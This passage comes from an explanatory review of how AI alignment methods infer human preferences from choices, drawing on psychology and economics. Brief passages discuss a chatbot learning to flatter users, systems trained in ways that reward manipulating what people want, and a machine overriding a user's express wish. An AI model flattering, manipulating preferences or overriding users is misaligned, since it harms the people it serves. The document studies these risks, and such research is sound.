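Response times could also help with the problem of treating many people as one. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer A, with a gap of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 3. If b is 1, A wins 62% of comparisons, although the average gap favours B by 0.2. Response times can reveal the minority's stronger preference, because the minority answers more than twice as fast.

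*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each response time so that the weighted choices average out to the mean gap. When b is 1, a choice made after 0.25 units of time counts as 3 votes, one made after 0.5 counts as 1, and one made after 2 counts as almost none. The method can estimate b from the response times, and it works even if each person answers only one question and stays anonymous.

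They tested it on an experiment in which 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. An earlier economics paper, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), had found that response times helped predict choices in an experiment of the same kind. The new test was whether anonymous, pooled answers could recover the average person's trade-off between money and delay. The target was the average of separate estimates for each participant. The similarity to this target, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.998 with response times and about 0.993 without.

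This improvement with human data is real but small, and it comes from a problem with two unknowns. The method also rests on strong assumptions. Everyone must have the same boundary b, or cautious people will look indifferent, and everyone's evidence must be equally noisy. If one person's values, boundary and noise are all twice as large as another's, their choices and times are identical, so we can't tell from the times that the first person cares more.

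Response times are also harder to interpret for text, because someone comparing two long explanations of the moon landing spends most of the time reading, whereas a contractor comparing two short robot clips spends most of it watching or deciding. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for aligning language models don't record response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing.

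### Decoys and cycles

The drift-diffusion model still gives each option one value, so it can't explain the decoy effect. The psychologists Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend extended it to do so in multialternative decision field theory, published in 2001. In their model, attention moves between attributes such as price and quality, and options inhibit one another, most strongly when they are similar. A decoy compares badly, so its total becomes negative. This reverses the inhibition and raises the total of the similar option that beats the decoy, so IIA fails as it does in experiments. Researchers would need records of full rankings, with every answer that was on the screen, to test such a model on RLHF data.

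Cycles need only pairs, and a different line of work deals with them by giving up the single score. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a model that predicts P(y over y′), the probability that people prefer one answer to another. These probabilities can form a cycle. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to produce the answer people prefer. The solution is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe it by an equation equivalent to

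π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/α),

where W(y) is how often answer y wins against answers from π* itself. This is the best policy from the DPO derivation, with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate changes as the policy does, so an answer no longer has a fixed value.

In the earlier moon-landing vote, Bradley–Terry favoured the astronaut answer. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning always gives the rocket answer, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, it gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning doesn't solve the decoy problem, because it still assumes that a third answer can't affect the probability that people prefer one answer to another.

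Several teams have since produced faster algorithms for the same game, while Horwitz and colleagues change its goal. One answer might win half the time against every rival, and another might win 90% of the time against half of its rivals and 10% against the rest. Both win 50% of the time on average. A risk-sensitive player that counts only the worst half of its results would score the first answer at 50% and the second at 10%. Horwitz and colleagues report that policies trained this way were safer, with no significant loss in average win rate. They aim to protect the people whom an average overlooks, and their method is not meant to describe how anyone reaches a judgement.

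### What counts as a test on real people?

Much of this work uses simulated people because, as *Human irrationality* points out, experimenters have no record of a real person's true reward to check their results against. Tests on human data therefore need a substitute for the true reward. Evans and colleagues used other people's intuitions, Echenique and colleagues used further choices by the same participants, and KTO's developers used the quality of the finished language model.

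By the last standard, KTO has the strongest record, because engineers have used it on large collections of human feedback and it often beats DPO. Of the borrowed ideas, though, it has the weakest claim to describe the people who gave that feedback. Response times have a better psychological basis and one encouraging result with 98 people, but the tests closest to RLHF used simulated response times or none. The evidence for learned planners and variable β comes from simulated errors. A company could cheaply gather some of the missing human evidence by recording response times and repeating some comparisons with the wording or order changed, then checking which behavioural model best predicts the repeated answers.

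## What do alignment methods offer the study of human choice?

Machine learning has borrowed a great deal from psychology and economics, and researchers in those fields now use some of its methods. Psychologists use a form of IRL as an established tool for explaining how people work out what others want. Economists are starting to use machine-learning estimators on problems too large for Rust's method. Other researchers train large networks to predict human choices, or apply IRL to language models as if the models were the people under study.

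### How people read each other's goals

Anyone who watches a stranger stop, turn round and hurry back will guess at a reason. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people make such guesses by running a model of planning in reverse, and they liken this to IRL. The observer assumes that the other person acts more or less rationally, and applies Bayes' rule:

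P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The model finds the probability of the actions given a goal by solving a Markov decision process for that goal and applying the logit rule. Here β measures how reliably the observer expects the other person to take the best action.

Suppose a walker goes round the end of a wall instead of through a gap in it. Going round adds two steps to the route to goal B but none to the route to goal A. With β at 1, a walker heading for B would go round 12% of the time, and a walker heading for A would do so 50% of the time. If the two goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the walker is heading for A is now 81%. With β at 0.5 it is only 65%, because a less reliable walker is more likely to take the long way to B by mistake.

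In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. The table shows how closely four models' predictions correlated with the average ratings.

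| What the model assumes | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The goal is whatever the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple heuristic in the last row needs almost no planning, and it did nearly as well as the best model. The two differ mainly on a few trials where the latest move fitted A and B equally well. If the dot had earlier gone round the wall rather than through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the heuristic rated them about equal. People evidently took the whole path into account, but most of the trials couldn't have shown this.

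Later models also infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work from 2017 in which the observer allows for the other person being wrong about the world, as Alice would be if she set off for a noodle bar that had closed. *What people learn from punishment* uses inverse planning to model how people who see an authority punish someone judge the wrongness of the punished act and the authority's motives. The model predicted these judgements in scenarios that the researchers had not used to fit it. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* extends the approach to predicting emotions, and describes it as extensively used in research on how people understand actions.

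A later study, *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, qualifies the theory. Participants watched virtual agents that valued different features of their surroundings, and nearly all the participants learned what the agents valued. But their predictions of what an agent would do next were better explained by a mixture of two strategies: reasoning from its goals, as in IRL, and learning which actions it tended to take, as in imitation learning.

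These experiments test how people explain behaviour, not how they behave. An observer may assume that a friend follows the logit rule when the friend actually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Inverse planning helps to identify the assumptions about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann argued people must share, but it does not show that those assumptions are correct.

### Estimating rewards when there are too many states

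Rust's method solves the soft Bellman equations again for every guess at the reward, which is practical only when there are few states. Ten extra variables with 20 possible values each would multiply the number of states by about 10 trillion. The researcher would also have to estimate how likely each state is to lead to every other state.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* avoids estimating these transition probabilities. Its method, GLADIUS, trains a neural network to represent Q, the value of an action. Q has to make the recorded choices probable and satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which contains the average value of the next state. Each record contains only one next state, and substituting its value for the average biases the estimate of Q. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9.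 Even the correct Q then has an average squared error of 0.9² × 25 = 20.25, because the next state's value has a variance of 25. Minimising this error would favour a wrong Q that gives the two states similar values.

GLADIUS therefore trains a second network, m, to predict the average value of the next state, and subtracts the variation around that prediction. With β at 1, the quantity it averages over the records is

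−log π_Q(a | s) + 1_anchor · [ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − m(s, a))² ],

where π_Q is the logit policy for Q. The "anchor" is one action in each state whose reward r the researcher already knows, such as replacing an engine at a known price, and 1_anchor is 1 for that action and 0 for any other. Training adjusts Q to lower this quantity and m to raise it, which makes m a better predictor. The reward of any other action is then Q(s, a) − γ · m(s, a).

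The test used simulated records of Rust's bus workshop. Keeping an engine cost 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing it cost 5. With records of 1,000 buses over 100 periods, GLADIUS's estimated rewards were off by 0.52% on average, against 0.71% for Rust's method, a difference well within the variation between runs. Rust's method had the advantage of being given the transition probabilities and the correct form of the reward. The rewards inferred from a network that only imitated the manager's choices were off by 72%.

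The comparison looks different at high mileages, which the manager rarely let a bus reach. The table shows the estimated reward for keeping the engine.

| Mileage | Times recorded | True reward | Rust's method | GLADIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.01 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −5.06 | −4.97 |
| 8 | 1 | −8 | −8.09 | −7.63 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −10.12 | −9.36 |

GLADIUS was less accurate where records were scarce than where they were plentiful. The average error obscures this gap because it weights each state by how often it occurs. The gap matters to an economist who wants to know what would happen if engines became more expensive, since managers would then keep them longer and run them to the high mileages where records are scarce.

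GLADIUS is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which variables matter. The team added up to 100 irrelevant variables to each record, giving about 10^130 possible states, far too many for Rust's method. GLADIUS's average error rose to 2.5% with five such variables and 11.4% with 100.

GLADIUS skips the transition probabilities but still assumes that the manager's expectations were accurate, because it learns from what actually happened next. If the manager overestimates how fast mileage builds up and replaces engines early, the method will attribute this to an especially strong dislike of maintenance costs. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of accurate expectations strong and sometimes dubious. They also describe a study of professional tennis that instead fixes the reward, at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and infers players' beliefs from their serves. The study attributes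 the players' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

Some of this work now uses economists' own data or appears in their journals. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a related estimator by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt in 2025. In 2026 Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang applied adversarial IRL to readers of serial fiction, using the text of the chapters as part of the state. They used the option to stop reading as the anchor, giving it a reward of zero. They estimated that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free. Rawat and Rust report that their model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour changed in a field experiment, which is a much harder test than simulated bus data.

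The field's ordinary practice has changed less. According to Rawat and Rust, most work on dynamic discrete choice still specifies and estimates transition probabilities. Rawat generally finds that exact methods match or beat reinforcement learning wherever a computer can run them. Economists also need to know how uncertain their predictions are. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* addresses this need, and warns that a misspecified model can bias the rewards and invalidate inferences about untried policies. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in engineering, where Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24% on its own measure.

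### Does the behaviour fit any utility?

GLADIUS and Rust's method return a reward for any data, without checking whether the behaviour is consistent with maximising any utility function. Krishnamurthy starts with that check.

Suppose that on Monday tea costs £1 and cake £2, and a customer buys one tea and two cakes for £5. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the customer buys two teas and one cake, again for £5. Tuesday's basket would have cost only £4 on Monday, so on Monday the customer seems to prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only £4 on Tuesday, when the customer chose the other one. No fixed utility function that rises with each good can explain both purchases.

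Afriat's theorem, from economics, generalises this check to any number of purchases. Let p_k be the prices on day k and x_k the basket bought. A utility function fits the data exactly when there are numbers u_k and positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of days j and k,

u_j − u_k ≤ λ_k · (cost of x_j at prices p_k − cost of x_k at prices p_k).

Here u_k is the utility of the basket bought on day k, and λ_k is what an extra pound was worth that day. In the example, each basket was £1 cheaper on the day the customer rejected it, so the condition requires Tuesday's utility to be below Monday's and Monday's to be below Tuesday's, which is impossible. A computer can check the condition by linear programming. If the data satisfy it, each solution gives a utility function that fits the data, so the method yields a set of possible utility functions.

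Passing the test can mean very little, because if prices never changed, no set of purchases could fail. Krishnamurthy therefore has the observer change the conditions the subject faces. He also gives a statistical version of the test for noisy data, since a strict test would reject anyone who made a single mistake. In his main example, a drone varies its movements and checks whether a radar's responses maximise some utility.

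Engineers have mostly taken the idea from economics, but they have added a wider range of behaviour to test. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 study of YouTube comments that tests whether choices fit a person who weighs the value of outcomes against the effort of attending to them. A person with limited attention might pass this test but fail the ordinary one, which ignores that effort.

### Large networks as theories of choice

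The economists infer a reward so that they can explain choices or predict them under new conditions. A large enough neural network can predict choices without inferring a reward. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than any earlier experiment. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, they trained an unrestricted network to see how predictable the choices were, then trained others that were each constrained to follow a particular theory. One could learn any curve for the value of money but had to value each gamble independently of the other in the pair.

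Networks built on expected utility or prospect theory predicted choices less accurately than the unrestricted network, even when they could learn the best possible curves. The remaining gap arose largely because how people value one gamble depends on the other gamble on offer, which the logit model with fixed values doesn't allow. Peterson's team then built a model that switches between two curves for money and two for probability depending on the pair of gambles, and it predicted choices nearly as well as the unrestricted network. By comparing the theories with the unrestricted network, the researchers could see that the theories were missing something and then look for it.

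In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on these online choices were poor at predicting choices made in laboratories, apparently because the online participants answered more noisily.

The Centaur model applies the same approach to much more of psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 experiments as text, with over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. This is supervised fine-tuning on ordinary participants' choices instead of expert answers. For people left out of training, Centaur gave the recorded choice a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for models psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. It beat those models in all but one experiment, and also predicted choices in tasks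 with a new cover story or a changed structure.

Critics object that predicting choices isn't the same as explaining them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits, when people manage about seven, and that it gave reaction times of a millisecond when prompted to. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. In some cases Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, so it was probably relying on patterns in the sequence of answers rather than on an understanding of the task.

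The bus workshop illustrates the objection, because the network that imitated the manager learned what they did but implied the wrong costs. Binz and colleagues partly answer it. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple psychological model missed, then used them to improve the simple model. The improved model predicted about as well as Centaur, and a person could read it. Centaur, like Peterson's network, served as a benchmark for a theory. Neither has replaced the smaller models psychologists use to explain choices.

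### What reward does a language model follow?

Nobody knows a person's true reward, but researchers can choose a reward, train a language model on it, and test whether IRL recovers it. They can also give the model the same request thousands of times.

Jared Joselowitz and colleagues tried this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) with models trained by RLHF to avoid toxic language. They treated the models' outputs as expert demonstrations and looked for a reward that explained them, using the clear-margin rule from Ng and Russell's first algorithms. The best recovered reward agreed with human preferences in more than 80% of cases. However, different rewards explained the same model, and the results were sensitive to how the team estimated the reward.

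An auditor who has both the trained model and its reference policy could skip this search, because DPO's formula already gives an implicit reward for every answer. But the formula gives one for any change in a model, including a change caused by a training fault. A separate reward model is useful only if it is simpler than the language model and still predicts how the language model will respond to new requests.

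*The Alignment Auditor* (2025), by Matthieu Bou and colleagues, handles the ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows as evidence accumulates. An auditor can use the distribution to identify requests for which the inferred reward is unreliable. The team tested the method on a model trained to be less toxic, so the goal was again known in advance.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker weighs being informative against being kind, to estimate the weights that best describe a language model's answers. It presents IRL as a way to probe the rewards that RLHF produces, and suggests that models of how people infer one another's goals could provide a benchmark for those rewards.

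These audits are still research demonstrations, and researchers have mostly used them to look for goals they already had in mind. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot has learned to flatter users would need a method that finds goals nobody listed. Even a reward that perfectly separates toxic answers from harmless ones may not reveal flattery.

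## Should a machine pursue what choices reveal?

A system can predict what people will choose without serving their interests. Suppose a man opens a social media app at 11 p.m., meaning to look for ten minutes. He is still scrolling at midnight, and the next morning he says he wishes he had stopped. A good enough model predicts both the scrolling and the complaint, but the company running the app still has to decide which to act on. Economists have argued about this kind of decision since the 1930s.

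### Choice as the definition of preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant to remove mental states from the concept altogether. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* says he wanted to tell, from a consumer's choices alone, whether a price change had left them better off. Shoppers reveal a preference for the basket they buy over any other they could have afforded. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this with physics. A ball rolls down a slope as if it were minimising a certain quantity, and physicists find this description useful although nobody thinks the ball deliberates.

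By this standard the man prefers scrolling, and his complaint doesn't count. The best reason to accept the standard is that nobody else has to judge how he should spend his evening. A company that overrides his choice needs some other standard for what is good for him. Bernheim argues that inferring people's well-being from their choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties.

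Amartya Sen attacked the definition in a 1973 lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006) summarises his point that satisfying the preference a choice reveals need not make the person better off. People also choose out of commitment, habit or error. The man might keep scrolling because a friend has posted about an illness and he feels he owes it to her to read on. He might also be scrolling out of habit, have lost track of the time, or be enjoying himself. The app records the same behaviour in all four cases.

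*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses Sen's best-known example, a guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. The decoy effect has the same form, in that adding an option makes people more likely to choose an existing one. But the guest has a good reason, politeness, while few shoppers would defend being swayed by a decoy. Choices alone therefore don't show which inconsistencies we should respect.

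### Keeping the choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to keep choice as the standard even when people are inconsistent. They describe each choice by the options available and by "ancillary conditions", such as the wording of a question or the time of the decision. These conditions may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

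Suppose the man sets a ten-minute limit when the app offers him one in the afternoon, but ignores it at night. He doesn't unambiguously choose either stopping after ten minutes or scrolling until midnight over the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them. But it ranks both above scrolling until 3 a.m. if he never does that when he could stop earlier.

The criterion also can't go in a circle, even if his choices between pairs do. Suppose x were unambiguously chosen over y, y over z, and z over x. If he were offered all three, he couldn't choose any of them, because each would be ruled out by one of the others. But he has to choose something, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion settles more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

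How much it settles depends on how strongly the man's choices conflict. Suppose he gives anything in the future half the weight he will give it when it arrives, and that an hour of scrolling is worth 6 to him and a rested morning is worth more than 6.

| Value of a rested morning | Afternoon: stop or scroll | Night: stop or scroll | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or 3 | 5 or 6 | None |
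| 13 | 6.5 or 3 | 6.5 or 6 | Stop |

Many economists who use this model remove the halving, treat 10 and 6 as the true values, and conclude in both cases that he should stop. Bernheim and Rangel object that choices alone can't justify this conclusion. The better guide may be his choice in the afternoon, when he isn't tempted, or his choice at night, if people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Asking him in the afternoon which choice he trusts doesn't help, because he would again be choosing away from the temptation.

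Counting his choices doesn't settle the question either. The app might record 300 nights of scrolling and a single afternoon when he set a limit, but only because it shows him the feed every night and offered the limit once.

Bernheim and Rangel, however, would discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking the wrong way do not want to be run over. If the man thinks it is 11.20 when it is midnight, his decision to continue is suspect for the same reason. If he continues despite a clock on the screen, this argument gives the company no reason to ignore his choice. Bernheim and Rangel make a stronger case about addictive drugs, citing evidence from neuroscience that repeated use makes the brain misjudge rewards when it meets cues associated with the drug. A company would need similar evidence about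 feeds before treating all late-night scrolling as a malfunction.

### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Other behavioural economists go further and try to infer what a person would have chosen without the mistakes, which critics and defenders both call "preference purification". In one proposal, by Han Bleichrodt and colleagues, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers are inconsistent. The doctor fits prospect theory to them, replaces the estimated loss aversion and misjudged probabilities with unbiased values, and chooses with the corrected model. This is the same procedure as reward inference with a model of human bias, such as IRL that allows for hyperbolic discounting.

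Purification has a serious defence. The philosopher Daniel Hausman regards a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all things considered. Judgements can be wrong, and the man himself says that he made a mistake, so correcting his judgement needn't replace his values with someone else's.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this approach assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell. They cite an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money, but $7.12 when selling a mug they had been given. The selling price is 2.28 times the choosing price, close to the usual loss-aversion estimate of 2.25. An economist who treats loss aversion as a bias can therefore divide the selling price by 2.25 and get roughly the choosing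 price. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do, but there may be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If there isn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination, and the display can sway him too. Even if rationality required a fixed ranking, he might have to pick one arbitrarily, and Joe would hardly have had that ranking all along.

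A perfectly rational version of the scrolling man might likewise find no fact about whether an hour of amusement is worth an hour of sleep. His regret is evidence, but it too is a judgment made at a particular moment, when he is tired and the amusement is over. Infante and colleagues describe a similar effect in a study of office workers choosing snacks for the following week. The workers picked more unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, even though the delivery time was the same.

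The objection doesn't make every correction arbitrary. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. They also accept that a model with two competing systems may describe a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. The man's case looks more like the drug user's if he has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time, and more like Joe's if he only grumbles once a month.

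### Why better prediction doesn't settle it

AI researchers met the same difficulty when they asked how a machine could do better than the people it learns from. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even with these practical obstacles removed, he considered finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants a wide-open problem. Two years later, he led the first work on RLHF for robots and games.

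The table for the scrolling man records that he scrolls at night, sets a limit in the afternoon and complains the next morning. A perfect copy of him would do all three. To serve him better than he serves himself, a machine has to leave out some of this behaviour, and its model of his mistakes determines which parts. Christiano therefore calls this model "the main affair". Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but here greater accuracy only produces better imitation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has the same practical implication, since it shows that values can't be separated from irrationality using behaviour alone. Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving across town, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

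Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, make a similar argument about systems already in use. They compare behavioural data to sonar. A designer needs a psychological model to turn clicks into an estimate of what the user wants, just as a submarine commander needs a physical model to turn an echo's delay into a distance. Their example is a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner used to limit himself to a few small bags of crisps. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry replaces them with large ones.

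They also report an audit of Facebook's news feed, which ranked posts by how likely the user was to engage with them. The feed placed posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower for users in India. This held even after the auditors allowed for how interesting users found the posts. Users said they valued both groups' posts equally, though people may understate such a bias in a survey. The auditors didn't find the pattern in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where users choose more deliberately, and time pressure increased the bias in a laboratory version of the task. These results suggest that the feed had learned from users' automatic reactions.

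Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking a sample of users what they were glad to have seen, then using the answers to interpret everyone's behaviour. Suppose users click on 20% of quarrels and 10% of long articles, but are glad to have seen only 30% of the quarrels they open and 80% of the articles. Ranking by clicks would put the quarrels first, even though users open and are glad to have seen 8% of the articles and only 6% of the quarrels. The method can help without being perfect. Search engines, for example, improved once their designers allowed for people's tendency to click on results near the top.

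The survey doesn't avoid the economists' dispute, though. Kleinberg and colleagues say they can't hope to measure true preferences, and use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. That definition favours the man's afternoon choice over his choice at night, which is defensible, but the data don't establish it. More deliberate behaviour also can't simply stand in for full deliberation. Writing a comment takes more thought than clicking, but a designer who wants to know what users would choose with still more thought has to assume how the bias shrinks beyond the range of the data. RLHF comparisons have this problem too, since a choice made in a few seconds, as with the robot clips, is more deliberate than a click but hardly a considered judgement.

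### Keeping the machine uncertain

The methods described so far infer a reward and then act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats inference and action as parts of one game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the human acts.

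This gives the machine a reason to ask before it does something the human might hate, and the human a reason to teach. Suppose the man enjoys a quarrel but marks it "not interested" because he wants to see fewer of them in future. Ordinary IRL would treat this as evidence of what he likes at that moment. In the cooperative game, he presses the button because he expects the machine to learn from it, and the machine can interpret the press as teaching.

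The game was hard to solve with the first method, which had to consider every plan that assigns a human action to each possible θ. With five actions and ten values of θ, there are about 9.8 million such plans for a single step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the human already knows θ to work out the human's action separately for each value, so the work no longer grows exponentially with the number of values. In the larger games they could then solve, the human taught the robot, the robot interpreted the teaching correctly, and the human did better as a result.

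The new method also lets the designer drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, but the designer must replace it with another behavioural model. Suppose a machine gives an 80% probability that the man wants to stop at midnight. It asks him, and he says "keep going". Under a model in which people always ask for what they want, the probability falls to zero. Under a model in which people who want to stop still say "keep going" 70% of the time, it falls only to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.20), or 74%, and the machine might close the app against his express wish. That would be right if the 70% is accurate, but intolerable otherwise. The machine's uncertainty about θ protects him only if it is also uncertain about how he chooses.

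Current assistants face the same problem. *MindZero* (2026) presents a method that infers a user's goals and beliefs from their actions as they happen, so that a machine can help without being told how. The method builds on inverse planning, so it still needs some account of what a person with a given goal would do.

### When the system changes what people want

Cooperative IRL also assumes that θ stays fixed. A feed that the man uses every night may change what he wants, and so may a chatbot. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, extends the Markov decision process so that the person's θ can change during a run, partly because of what the AI system does. The same event can then be good by one θ and bad by another, so the designer has to decide which θ to judge it by.

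Suppose the company could replace the man's current feed for a month with one of two others, and either would change his tastes. The scores are out of 10.

| Feed | Judged by his values at the start | Judged by his values at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Present feed | 5 | 5 |
| Political quarrels | 3 | 9 |
| Astronomy lessons | 3 | 9 |

If the company maximises his satisfaction at the end, it has a reason to turn him into someone who loves quarrels. If it goes by his values at the start, it protects him from the quarrels but also denies him an interest in astronomy that he would be glad to have. Allowing only changes that are good by both sets of values rules out both. Many people would accept the astronomy and reject the quarrels, but the two changes score the same, so their reason must be how the change comes about or what he comes to value.

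Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each may permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also show that existing training methods can reward a system for influencing people in questionable ways. Bernheim and Rangel accept a similar limitation when they leave conflicting choices unranked. An economist can leave two options unranked, but a feed must still choose what to show.

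Some writers conclude that preferences are the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticises the view that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's preferences added together. It proposes aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. We expect a good librarian to be honest and to respect a reader's requests, not to maximise anything about the reader. For a feed, the standards might include enforcing a time limit that the user has set and never making it hard to leave. This avoids having to decide whether what the man wants at night or what he wants in the morning is his real preference. But people will still disagree during the negotiation, and someone will have to weigh what they want.

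*Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) returns to the problem of influence. It argues that people have preferences at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and form them partly through their dealings with AI systems. A company that measures only satisfaction therefore can't tell whether a system respects its users or has led them to want what it provides. The paper recommends representing these levels and how they change, instead of aligning a system with people's preferences at a single moment.

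For the scrolling man, that would mean recording his limits, his reasons and his later regrets as well as his clicks, and checking whether his stated goals drift towards whatever the feed supplies. This would not prove manipulation, because people also change their minds for good reasons. The company could learn more by giving some consenting users a feed that doesn't adapt to them and comparing how their goals change with how the goals of users on the adaptive feed change.
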